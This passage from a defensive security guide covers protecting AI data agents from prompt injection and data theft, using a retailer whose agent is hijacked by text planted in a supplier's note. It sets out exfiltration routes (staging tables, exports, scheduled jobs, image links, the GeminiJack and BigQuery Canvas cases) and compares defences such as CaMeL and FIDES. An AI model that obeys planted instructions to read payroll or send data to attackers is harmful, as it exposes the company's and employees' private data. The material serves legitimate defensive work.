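The quality of the policy may matter as much as the system that enforces it. *Progent* (2025) has a model write a policy for each task. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it with GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% under their own policies, because the generated rules often blocked legitimate values the model hadn't anticipated. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent and its own system with hand-written policies and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no successful attacks on either. Under attack, the two systems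 completed similar shares of tasks (59.7% and 58.8% in banking, and 88.5% and 86.7% in office work). The studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Data agents need tighter rules for reading than many of these systems apply. *Progent* lets agents use non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, which is sensible when the main danger is an unwanted payment. But data theft starts with a read, so a data agent's permissions have to specify which tables it can read as well as which tools it can use.

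### The objection from exploratory work

Analysts object that they can't list the tables they'll need in advance, because a question such as "why did returns rise?" might lead to deliveries, then weather, then staffing. Measurements partly support this objection. At least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the initial plan lacked, and 29 of Sharma and colleagues' 100 tasks specified too little for automatic approval. Those were mostly routine errands, so the shares would probably be higher for open-ended analysis.

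One approach is to give the agent narrow permissions at first and widen them as the work proceeds. *ATrust* (2026) trains a model to decide when to widen them. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 50.19% of the time against an undefended agent. Against ATrust, two kinds of attack designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded 8.26% and 12.11% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a success rate of about one in eight is far too high for an agent that handles payroll. Once untrusted text can influence the decision to widen access, attackers will target that decision.

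A person can make the decision instead, but this calls for caution because testers in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands. The request should go to the table's owner and show the user's original question rather than the agent's explanation of why it needs the data, since planted text may have influenced that explanation. After approval, the agent should start a new session without the earlier notes in its context. Snowflake already requires a new session because a ceiling can't change during one. Lahjouji and Colaco suggest a more flexible system that would let users request looser restrictions within policy limits, but they know of no deployed agent that offers this.

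A better response, where the work allows it, is to use two agents. The retailer's analysts could have one with broad access to sales, weather and staffing figures, through views that leave out free text from customers and suppliers. It would send its answers only to the analyst. The other agent would read the delivery notes and have access to little else. The analysts could no longer explore comments and figures together, and someone would have to check the views for outsiders' text in unlikely places, such as a customer's name.

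The objection to fixed queries and strict plans is convincing for analysts. It doesn't justify the permissions the retailer originally granted, because summarising deliveries doesn't require exploring payroll. Even for analysts, the company can exclude its most sensitive tables and see whether anyone complains.

### Data that the task requires

Narrow permissions can't prevent an agent from misusing data it is allowed to use. In an early trial of Hagverdiyev's experiment, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed it because both the action and the account were within the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o only required the model to write something in its answer, so there was no tool call to block.

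Even if the retailer cut its agent back to the 60 tables it needs, a hijack could therefore still reach every supplier's delivery notes.

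## Controlling where query results can be written or sent

The retailer can control where its agent's results go, even though it can't remove the agent's access to the delivery notes. A data thief often gathers copies inside the company's cloud (staging), then moves them somewhere an unauthorised person can read them (exfiltration).

An internal copy may be more exposed than the original. A new BigQuery table inherits the permissions of its dataset, so if pay records are copied into the retailer's shared dataset, everyone who can read the summaries can read them too. Any job that later publishes that dataset will include the pay records. The copy passes the usual checks because the agent's account has permission to write to the destination. Netenrich, a security company, points out that a query that saves its results as a new table also avoids network alerts, because the data stays within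 Google's infrastructure.

If an outside company can already read the dataset where a query writes its results, the data has left the organization as soon as the query finishes. To judge a copy, a reviewer therefore needs to know who can read the destination as well as what the query does.

### Listing the agent's destinations

For each place the agent can write, the reviewer should ask who can read it now and what later copies it elsewhere. The retailer's answers might look like this:

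| Where the agent's output goes | Who can read it now | What copies it later |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset of summaries | Warehouse staff | The nightly job, to a portal that suppliers can read |
| Answer in the chat window | The manager who asked | The chat history, and any message the manager forwards |
| SQL text in the audit log | Security staff | An archive that an outside monitoring firm can read |

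The reviewer should then ask the same questions about each place that receives a copy, and continue until nothing copies the data any further. The shared dataset looks safe if the reviewer stops at the second column. The audit log is easy to forget as an output, but it records SQL that the agent writes.

Policy Analyzer can list the tables an agent can read and find where the agent's account has the `bigquery.tables.create` or `bigquery.tables.updateData` permission. To find later copies, the reviewer can search the job history for other accounts that have queried the same dataset, and search the audit logs for exports and copies.

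This list can't include every possible destination. An outsider can create a cloud project and give the agent's account permission to write to it. The retailer wouldn't see that permission because it belongs to the outsider's project. The retailer therefore also needs a rule that blocks unlisted destinations by default.

### Tables, exports, shares and scheduled jobs

Within the agent's own project, the safest arrangement is an output dataset that only the agent can write to and only its users can read. Other software that publishes some of the results should read them from a separate dataset with fixed columns.

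Saving query results to a table in another project is riskier because the company controls who can read its data, but the other project's owner controls who can write to the table. In its April 2026 threat model, Google Cloud describes a query that reads a company's data and saves the result in an attacker's project. Google Cloud recommends tight control of `bigquery.jobs.create`, but a data agent needs that permission for every query, so blocking the destination is more practical.

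An export writes data as files, usually to a Cloud Storage bucket, which may belong to an attacker or be open to the public. Most agents that answer questions never need to export a table, so the retailer can remove `bigquery.tables.export`. The ordinary Data Viewer role includes that permission, so the administrator would need to create a custom role without it. Removing the permission may not be enough, because the threat model also describes a query that exports its own results using `bigquery.jobs.create` and Cloud Storage permissions.

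A data share gives another organisation continuing access to a dataset. An agent shouldn't have `bigquery.datasets.update`, because it would let the agent change who can read a dataset. The company can also set an organisation policy that limits sharing to approved domains. If a dataset is already shared, neither measure stops the other organisation from reading whatever the agent adds, so the agent's output should never go into that dataset.

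Scheduled jobs can keep copying data long after a hijacked session has ended. Google Cloud gives the example of a scheduled query that regularly copies data to an external location, possibly under an account with wider permissions than the attacker's. Only administrators should therefore be able to create scheduled jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server*, developers can let an agent schedule queries or manage permissions by adding a tool called `run_bq_command` from a separate server. An agent that summarises deliveries does not need this tool.

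### Documents, tickets and messages

Access to a shared document can change at any time. A spreadsheet that only the finance team can open today may go to an outside auditor next month, along with anything an agent has written to it.

Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* explains that BigQuery blocks users from saving query results to Google Drive from inside a perimeter. However, Google Workspace's *Use Connected Sheets with VPC-SC protected data* (2022) announced that users can open protected datasets in Connected Sheets, which links a spreadsheet to BigQuery. The company therefore also has to control who can share spreadsheets outside the organisation, which it can do with Drive's own trust rules.

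The risk of letting an agent write to support tickets depends mainly on whether the customer can read what it writes. Many support systems keep internal notes and public replies in the same ticket, and may email each public reply to the customer. If the agent only needs to add internal notes, its tool should allow nothing else. For email and chat messages, the surrounding software, not the model, should choose the recipient from the case record.

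### Images and links in the chat window

A chat window can send data out just by displaying an answer. To show an image from another website, the user's browser sends that site the image's address. If a hijacked agent has put customer data in the address, the site's owner receives the data without the user clicking anything. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if someone opens it.

Noma Security found a flaw of this kind in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies. It reported the flaw to Google in June 2025 and published it that December as GeminiJack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, an attacker could plant a document, email or calendar event containing hidden instructions. When an employee ran an ordinary search, Gemini could follow those instructions, search other company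 data it was allowed to read, and include the findings in the address of an image in its reply.

An administrator had chosen in advance which sources Gemini could search, and Gemini could search all of them for every user's query. A harmless question could therefore lead Gemini to search unrelated email.

Google separated Gemini Enterprise from the related product Vertex AI Search and changed how both work with their retrieval and indexing systems. GeminiJack was a demonstrated vulnerability, and no theft is known to have used it.

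Designers should treat displaying an answer as an outgoing network connection. The chat window should load images only from servers the company controls and show a link's full address without fetching a preview. In separate research, Tenable noticed that Gemini no longer displayed images and links in the way that had once made this kind of theft easy. A company still needs to test each chat product it uses, because a fix in one may not apply to another from the same vendor.

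### The answer itself

An attacker gains nothing if the agent shows payroll data to an authorized finance director, but the same data leaks if the agent posts it in a channel with outside guests or saves it in a workspace the attacker can open.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* reports a flaw of the second kind in BigQuery Canvas, a shared workspace with an AI assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in a canvas's assistant and share the canvas with someone at another organisation. When the recipient sent the assistant any message, even a greeting, the assistant could query data the recipient was allowed to read. The results stayed in the canvas, where the attacker could read them, even if the recipient left without saving.

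Tenable reported this to Google on 16 December 2025. Google paid a bounty in January and planned to release a fix by 6 March. On 18 March, Google told Tenable it had added a warning for users. Tenable's advisory lists only that warning as the solution.

A warning is a weak defence here because the recipient may know the person who sent the canvas and cannot inspect the assistant's instructions. Anthropic's test of permission requests suggests that many recipients would proceed despite the warning.

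Running queries under the user's identity didn't prevent this leak, because the assistant read data with one user's permissions and saved the results where another could see them. Before saving a result in a shared location, software should check that everyone with access to that location is also allowed to read the underlying data. If it can't check, it should keep the result private until the person whose permissions it used decides to share it.

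### How a perimeter blocks a permitted transfer

With VPC Service Controls, Google's perimeter product, an administrator chooses which projects are inside the perimeter and which Google services to protect. According to Google Cloud, data can move freely inside the perimeter, but transfers to Google Cloud resources outside it fail by default. This check is separate from IAM.

Suppose a planted instruction tells the retailer's agent to copy delivery notes into a table in an attacker's project. IAM allows the read because the agent needs the notes for its work, and it allows the write because the attacker has given the agent's account access to the table. The perimeter still blocks the copy because the attacker's project is outside it.

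Companies can make exceptions with egress rules, which specify who may transfer data, through which service and to which project. Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls for BigQuery* gives a sample rule for reading files from another project, but the rule covers every identity and every Cloud Storage operation. If a company used it unchanged, the perimeter would also let its data agent write files to that project. It's safer to list only the accounts that need the exception and the operations they use.

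A perimeter can also break legitimate work. A writer for InfoQ says deployments fail mainly because teams don't map all their dependencies, and each pipeline and monitoring tool that crosses the boundary needs its own exception. Google offers a dry-run mode that logs the transfers a perimeter would block but still lets them through. The retailer should run it long enough to cover monthly and quarterly jobs.

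Some details specific to BigQuery can cause trouble:

- Perimeters don't work with BigQuery's Standard edition.
- Queries on protected data must run in a project inside the perimeter or one that an egress rule allows.
- Protecting Google's data-sharing service covers its exchanges and listings. To cover the shared datasets themselves, Google Cloud says the company must also protect the BigQuery API.

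VPC Service Controls does not block access to third-party services on the internet. If the retailer's agent can run Python on a machine with open internet access, it can send data to any website. The retailer therefore also needs a firewall that lets the machine contact only approved addresses.

Results on a user's screen are outside the perimeter too. When someone runs a query in BigQuery's web interface, the browser holds the results in local memory, and the user may be able to save them to a file or to Google Drive. Google Cloud suggests removing users' `bigquery.tables.export` permission, which disables all the export options but wouldn't stop anyone from copying text out of an agent's answer.

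### Equivalents on AWS, Snowflake and Databricks

The other large platforms offer similar protection, but they restrict different things:

| Control | What it restricts | Gap to check |
|---|---|---|
| Google VPC Service Controls | Transfers to Google Cloud resources outside a boundary | Third-party services on the internet |
| AWS data perimeter | Access involving untrusted identities, resources or networks | The company must combine several kinds of policy |
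| Snowflake data movement policies | Rows per statement, by type of movement | Repeated small queries, and data shares |
| Databricks serverless egress control | Outgoing connections from serverless computing | Storage locations that it allows automatically |

On **AWS**, a company has to build the boundary from several policies because no single control provides it. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes policies that let only trusted identities access trusted resources from expected networks. For a data agent, the most useful is a service control policy that stops the company's identities from accessing resources outside its organisation. It would block a write to an attacker's storage bucket even if the attacker had granted access. AWS describes these controls as coarse-grained and says they don't replace detailed permissions.

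**Snowflake** made its data movement policies generally available in August 2026. Snowflake's *Data movement policies* explains that administrators set a maximum number of rows for each type of movement, such as a download or a copy to external storage. A limit of zero blocks that type of movement. Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Data Movement Policies is now generally available*, tested a limit of 1,000 rows on a dummy salary table with 3,000 rows. A query for 1,000 rows succeeded and one for 1,001 failed.

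Because the limit applies to each statement, three queries could still retrieve the whole table. A row limit also does little to protect totals, since a query for total pay returns only one row. The limit for agents should be zero for payroll. In Kawabata's test, such a rule stopped a Cortex Agent from answering a question about employees.

Snowflake has a separate movement type for access by agents, but if an agent copies data to storage, Snowflake applies the rule for that kind of copy instead. An administrator who sets only the agent limit to zero could therefore leave exports open. Data shares aren't on the list of movement types.

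Administrators can attach these policies to a tag, such as one for salary data, and the tag can follow the data into new tables. The policy then protects the copy as well as the original, which is particularly useful against staging. Snowflake's guide to preventing exfiltration also describes account settings that restrict exports to approved storage.

**Databricks** has a restricted mode that blocks outgoing connections unless an administrator has approved the destination, according to the company's *What is serverless egress control?* This includes calls to external MCP servers, so an agent can't reach a newly connected tool until someone lists its address.

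However, the network policy allows storage registered as an external location in Unity Catalog, the Databricks permission system, even if it isn't listed separately. The policy therefore won't stop an agent from writing to one of those locations that a partner can read. It also covers only serverless computing, so companies that run Databricks on their own cloud machines need a firewall for those. Databricks' *Data exfiltration protection* warns that network controls alone don't stop authorised users from misusing their access. The same is true of a hijacked agent running under such a user's account.

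### Transfers inside the boundary and to partners

A perimeter around the retailer's whole project would have allowed the staging step, because payroll and the shared dataset were both inside it.

The retailer could do better with smaller boundaries. If it moved payroll to a separate project with its own perimeter and no egress rules, copying pay records into the shared dataset would mean crossing that perimeter, so the transfer would fail at the staging step, before the nightly job could publish anything. The InfoQ article recommends a similar arrangement, with no exceptions for the most sensitive systems and looser rules for ordinary analytics. Staff could then no longer combine pay and delivery data in one query unless an administrator allowed it.

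Data sent to approved partners is harder to control. AWS notes that some companies need to extend their perimeter to trusted business partners, but the attacker may be the partner itself, one of its employees, or someone using a stolen partner account. An egress rule can restrict which account sends data and where the data goes, but it can't distinguish a delivery summary from a list of salaries.

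The retailer can limit the damage by allowing only the publishing job's account to send data to the portal. The agent then can't send anything there directly, and the job can check each table and column against a fixed list. Google also offers perimeter bridges, which connect projects in different perimeters. A bridge gives each side equal access to the other, so an egress rule is better when data needs to move only one way.

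### What read-only access leaves open

Read-only access removes many destinations, because an agent that can't write anywhere can't stage data in a shared dataset or create a scheduled job. But administrators often use "read-only" to mean only that the agent can't change the company's own tables. Such an agent may still be able to write to a table in someone else's project if its query tool lets it choose where to save results.

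Some queries can also have effects outside the database. The `execute_sql` tool on Google's BigQuery MCP server accepts only `SELECT` statements, which normally just read data. Google Cloud warns that the tool can still have side effects if a query calls a remote function or a Python function. A remote function passes values from the query to another program, which could store them or send them on. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* recommends using a separate tool, `execute_sql_readonly`, where possible. The administrator should also check which functions the agent's account is allowed to call.

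Read-only database access has no effect on the answer, the images and links in it, or the agent's other tools, such as email.

The retailer could remove its agent's write permissions and have ordinary software save the summaries. The agent would return a carton count and a damage code, and the software would take the supplier number from the original note and add a row to a fixed table. A hijacked agent could still put a competitor's carton count in the attacker's row. But it could leak only a number or two with each summary, and it couldn't publish a table of salaries.

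## Keeping untrusted text from deciding what is queried

The supplier's note could start a theft because the model that read it also chose the next query. Developers can separate those two jobs so that a planted instruction achieves little even if a model treats it as legitimate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases such designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper examines ten kinds of agent, including one that answers questions by writing SQL.

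### Designs for an agent that writes SQL

The SQL agent in their example can query several databases and run Python to analyse the results or draw charts. It keeps revising its queries and code until it judges the answer good enough. In the naive design, it has full access to the databases and can run any code, and the only protection is filters that look for malicious requests and outputs. Text planted in a database row can then lead the agent to extract data, change it or run harmful code.

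**A plan fixed before the agent reads any data** removes much of that danger. The model writes the SQL and the analysis code from the user's question, and ordinary software runs both. No model sees the rows, so nothing in them can change the plan. A manager who asks how many cartons arrived last week still gets the same answer. But the agent can't look at the result, notice that one warehouse is missing and query again. If developers let a model check whether the answer is complete so that it can query again, the rows may influence the model. The fixed plan also doesn't help if the user pastes an attacker's text into the question.

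In a looser version, the model commits only to a list of tools before reading data and fills in the details later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show the weakness with a file assistant that may only find and move files. Planted text can still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive. Similarly, planted text could make a data agent that commits only to "run a query, then save the result" query payroll data, so the plan has to include the SQL itself.

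**A separate model without tools** suits the retailer better, because its agent has to read the notes. Willison proposed this arrangement, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. The main model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads that text but can't call any tools. Its output goes into a variable, which the main model can refer to by name without seeing the contents. For the delivery summary, the main model might produce this plan:

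1. Query yesterday's notes and store them as `$NOTES`.
2. Have the second model extract carton counts and damage codes, and store them as `$SUMMARY`.
3. Save `$SUMMARY` in the summaries table.

Ordinary software replaces each name with the real value when it runs the step. The paragraph about pay records reaches only the second model, which cannot query payroll.

The paragraph may still cause the second model to return false or misplaced data, such as 400 cartons instead of 40. If the model reads two suppliers' notes together, it might copy a competitor's figures into the attacker's summary. The retailer can prevent this by using a fresh copy of the model for each note, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern. A malicious note can then affect only its own summary.

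An agent that runs Python also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the network connections its work requires. Wang and colleagues attacked DB-GPT by planting Python or shell commands in the data. The attack worked in 16% to 68% of tests, depending on the model, but DB-GPT's sandbox kept the effects inside its container. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from leaking data in an answer or a chart.

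### Labels on the delivery notes and payroll

Information-flow control adds rules about what each piece of data may influence or reach. Software labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses two kinds of label.

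The integrity label marks text as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted text is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Only people who may read both sources may read anything derived from them. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Suppose the retailer labels the manager's question as trusted, the suppliers' notes as untrusted, and payroll as readable only by HR staff. It sets two rules:

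- Untrusted text must not influence which tables the agent reads or writes.
- Data may enter the supplier dataset only if suppliers are allowed to read it.

In the simplest version, one model reads everything, and its whole context becomes untrusted when a note enters it:

| Step | Model's context | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for the latest deliveries | Trusted | None needed |
| The agent queries the delivery notes | Trusted | Allowed |
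| The note with the planted paragraph arrives | Untrusted | None needed |
| The agent queries `INFORMATION_SCHEMA.TABLES` to look for pay records | Untrusted | Refused by the first rule |

The theft ends there, before the agent has found the payroll table. The software refuses any new choice of table once a note is in the context, so it would also have refused the query if the note had named `hr.payroll`. It doesn't have to recognise the paragraph as an attack to do this.

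The second rule covers transfers that begin with a trusted request. If an HR manager asked for pay figures and the agent tried to save them in the supplier dataset, the software would let the agent read the figures but block it from saving them there.

The first rule also blocks legitimate work. Suppose the manager asks the agent to look into any problems that suppliers mention. One note reports a faulty freezer at the loading dock, so the agent tries to query the maintenance table. The software blocks the query because a supplier's text led the agent to choose that table. In this simple version, the software would even block the agent from saving the delivery summary, because the model choosing where to save it has read the notes.

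FIDES solves the second of these problems by combining labels with the two-model design. It puts data into a variable only if the data would make the main model's context less trusted, so the main model can still read everything else. The retailer's agent could then save `$SUMMARY` because the choice of table depended only on trusted text.

For the freezer, developers could restrict the second model to a fixed list of answers, such as damage, shortage, equipment fault or none, and decide in advance which table the agent queries for each answer. A malicious supplier could then make the agent query the maintenance table unnecessarily, but not the payroll table. With four possible answers, each note can pass at most two bits of information to the main model. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but did not use it in their main tests, because few of the tasks required it.

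Labels can also protect the competitors' notes, which narrower permissions couldn't protect because the agent needs them. If only staff and supplier A may read A's notes, and only staff and supplier B may read B's, then only staff may read anything derived from both. The software would block it from being put where either supplier could see it. To keep its portal working, the retailer would need to produce a separate output for each supplier, or have someone in authority decide that all suppliers may see certain fields, such as carton counts.

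### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that their checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data can't flow directly to a place where its label forbids it. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent publishes summaries only for suppliers whose contracts the retailer plans to renew, a supplier with no summary could guess that its contract won't be renewed, although no contract data has moved. A stricter rule would stop the agent from writing anything outsiders can see after it might have read something confidential, but Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive to be practical.

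The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In the tests, every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used was marked as untrusted. A company has to work out for itself where outsiders can write.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. In its example, an instruction planted in a public bug report tells an agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but blocks the comment, because the context now contains private data and the comment would be public.

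The released version treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the retailer's developers forgot to label the query tool, its results, including the planted paragraph and the payroll table, would pass both rules. Microsoft has asked users whether it should adopt a stricter default. Until it does, the retailer should add a wrapper that treats any column without a label as untrusted and confidential. Some legitimate queries would fail at first. Staff would notice those failures, but they probably wouldn't notice a missing label.

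### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, extends the fixed plan. The main model writes a complete program before it sees any data, and a second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text when the program calls for it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python, and that CaMeL checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from. These checks require no change to the language model.

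The main model can't look at a tool's output first, so it has to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted the format, and had to add it before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Data agents should have less trouble, since a database already records the name and type of every column.

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that includes the banking tests described earlier. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes the results that CaMeL's developers published. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) each report a later comparison with CaMeL.

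| System | Successful attacks | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with o4-mini, developers' results | 1 of 963 | 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on the type of task |
| CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers' results | 0 of 963 | 1.4% to 53.8% |
| CaMeL, tested for *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| CaMeL, tested for *Agent-Sentry* | 0.7% | 31.0% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 0, compared with 152 without a defence | 41.0% to 59.0% |

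The security results are consistently strong. FIDES needed its rules as well as its variables, since 21 attacks succeeded when the researchers hid untrusted text but didn't enforce the rules. With the rules enforced, the benchmark counted three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected the results and rejected all three, bringing the count to zero. Across their tests, the rejected cases included attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did. For the retailer, a false carton count would be an attack of that kind, so the zero doesn't measure whether summaries would be accurate.

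The number of completed tasks varies much more, partly because some models handle the extra machinery badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 1.4% of CaMeL's travel tasks, while o4-mini completed 74.3%. With its rules not enforced, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, but 6.3 points fewer with the stronger o1. Today's models are better than any of these, so this part of the loss has probably shrunk.

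A better model can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a payment, and FIDES is meant to prevent that. It completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL's rules cut the number of tasks it completed to 18 of 48 with both models tested. The identical scores suggest that the limit comes from the rules rather than the models.

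Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons are somewhat unfair to the defended agents. The undefended agent acts freely in the tests, but many real products ask a person before any consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1% because it gives the main model the rules, so the model can account for them when it plans.

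If the retailer's agent saves text from a note today and reads it next week, the text may look like the company's own data. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping the labels attached from one request to the next. Like the other systems, it was built for tasks like AgentDojo's, and its tests use a version of that benchmark with several requests in a row. None of the results in the table comes from an agent exploring a data warehouse.

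### Rules inside the database

In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose enforcing such rules in the database, an approach they call Data Flow Control. Software adds the rule to each query before the database runs it. To prevent prompt injection, every row has a field that shows whether it has been checked for harmful text. New text from users or agents starts as unchecked, and the query drops any result that depends on an unchecked row.

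In their example, a merchant hides an instruction to delete the users table in the description of a matcha tea. An agent that requests product descriptions never receives that row, so it doesn't matter whether its model would have obeyed the instruction. The protection depends on how well the check catches such text, and the check might be a person's review or a simple search for suspicious patterns.

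The rule would be awkward for the retailer because it applies to whole rows. If one of yesterday's notes were still unchecked, a query for that day's total cartons would return no total, even though the total contains no text. The retailer could keep free text in a separate table so that the rule didn't affect the numbers.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) extends the idea with rules that name both a source and a destination. The retailer could use one to cancel any query that copies payroll into the supplier dataset. But the database checks each query separately, so it wouldn't detect the copy if the agent read the salaries into its context with one query and wrote them out with another. Summers and Wu leave sequences of agent actions to future work.

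Another kind of rule narrows this gap by requiring everything written to a table to come from a particular source:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED notes SINK summaries
CONSTRAINT notes.supplier_id = summaries.supplier_id
ON FAIL KILL
```

This rule cancels the query if a new summary doesn't come from a note with the same supplier number, so a query that wrote out a list of salaries would fail. The rule doesn't check the other columns, so the retailer would need further rules for those. The rule would also block the agent's normal summaries if a model wrote them outside the database, because the database couldn't trace them to a note. To avoid this, the retailer would have to run the summarising model as a function inside the query.

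Summers and Wu tested the system on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, and found almost no slowdown. The 2025 version was similarly fast on most queries in a standard analytical set. At that speed, a company can apply the rules to every query, but the tests didn't measure how many attacks on a data agent the rules would stop. The system also doesn't yet cover queries that use negation or recursion.

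### Relying on training and filters

Training a model to resist injection, marking untrusted text in the prompt and filtering for attacks all reduce the number of hijacks, but they don't limit what a hijacked agent can do.

The best argument for relying on these measures is that they let an analyst's agent explore. The agent can read a comment and choose its next query based on what the comment says, which the strictest designs forbid. Models have also become much better at resisting attacks, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show. And resistance to planted text can prevent false summaries, something that rules about tables and destinations can't do.

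*Agent-Sentry* uses a trained classifier to judge tool calls and sends only a few of them to a language model. In its own evaluation, it blocked 94.3% of attacks and completed 95.1% of tasks, while CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks. It was also about six times as fast as CaMeL. But it let through 5.7% of attacks, around eight times as many as CaMeL. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that can read only sales totals, but it is far too high for one that can read payroll.

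Results against fixed attacks can also make these defences look stronger than they are. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time and bypassed 12 other defences of this general kind with similar ease. The study tested older models, and current ones would probably do better. But a company would still have to rely on the model to resist future attacks, which it can't predict.

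Instructions in the prompt can lose their effect during a long session. Wang and colleagues tested this by sending many ordinary requests before one that the agent's policy should have blocked. The attack succeeded in 24% of tests on BigQuery's agent and none on Databricks's. On DB-GPT, it succeeded in 12% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and 44% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Repeating the policy throughout a session may help, but a rule in the surrounding software still applies if the model stops following the policy.

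Filters also cause false alarms. Delivery notes contain many harmless requests, such as "please return the pallets", so a filter strict enough to catch every planted instruction would probably block ordinary notes.

The retailer should still choose a model that resists prompt injection, and may want a filter, because fewer hijacks mean fewer false summaries and fewer refused queries for staff to investigate. But the retailer shouldn't treat a good test result as a reason to give the agent access to payroll.

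### Choosing which calls need approval

A person can allow a legitimate call that a rule would otherwise block, such as the query about the freezer. But asking someone to approve every call isn't practical. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the number of approval requests grows with the number of questions, the agent's repeated attempts and its database queries.

The usual rule for when to ask for approval can also be wrong for a data agent. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only calls without asking and requests approval for the rest, which makes sense if the main danger is damage to files. In a data theft, the first harmful step is a read, so a data agent should ask before it uses a dataset outside its normal work. It should also ask before it sends data to a new destination, or to an existing one that new people can read. Routine queries on the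 delivery notes don't need approval.

Labels can further reduce the number of approval requests, because software can skip the request for any call that complies with the rules. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. Adding labels and rules reduced that to 32, and FIDES needed 19.

Prudentia also lets a person vouch for a piece of untrusted data once, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate calls. This is reasonable for a short message from a colleague that the user has read in full, but a poor choice for a day's delivery notes, because any instruction in them could then direct the agent's queries. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar option for releasing confidential data. Whether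 to release it depends on the situation, so a person should approve each release separately.

The person needs enough information to judge the call. Microsoft's current prompt names the tool and the label that caused the block, and the company describes its approvals as coarse. For the payroll query, the retailer's software could show something like this:

> The delivery agent is requesting access to 14 columns, including salary and bank account, and 2,300 rows of `hr.payroll`, which it has not read before. The user asked for a summary of the latest deliveries. Text from a supplier's note influenced this query.

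For a transfer, the notice should also name the destination and everyone who can read it. The software should take these facts from the query, the permissions and the labels, not from the model. Kolluri and colleagues also recommend showing the labels and the data's origin, but leave the design of such notices to future work.

People may approve even clear requests without reading them if they see too many. Both Microsoft research teams warn of this confirmation fatigue. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. The approval counts above don't measure this problem, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve every legitimate call and stop every attack. The counts show that labels can reduce interruptions, but not that people make better decisions when they are interrupted less often.

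The retailer can test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a harmless request that they ought to refuse. It should also record how often they refuse real requests. If a reviewer has approved every request for months, the agent's permissions may be too narrow for its work, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the requests.

The software should refuse some requests without sending them to a reviewer, such as the payroll query, because the delivery agent never needs that data. The reviewer can then focus on cases like the freezer, where the right answer depends on the circumstances.

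## Detecting misuse and containing it

Narrower permissions and a fixed publishing list would have protected the retailer's payroll, but a hijacked agent could still misuse the delivery notes. An administrator might also grant the agent too much access again. The retailer therefore needs a way to detect and stop a hijack.

Misuse is difficult to detect because the agent has permission for everything it does. Microsoft (2026) warned in January that data theft through an agent may blend in with the agent's normal activity, which makes it much harder to detect than direct access to a database. An alert has to rely on other signs: the agent reads a table it has never read before, does so just after reading an outsider's text, or sends the result somewhere new.

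Companies have the same problem with dishonest employees. Google Cloud's threat model for BigQuery describes an insider who uses legitimate access to collect data for personal gain or espionage, for example by regularly downloading more customer data than the job requires. It recommends monitoring access logs, scanning query results for sensitive information, and using software that learns each user's habits and flags unusual queries or volumes. These measures also work for agents. Google Cloud also recommends security training, which helps less here because the person using the agent has done nothing wrong.

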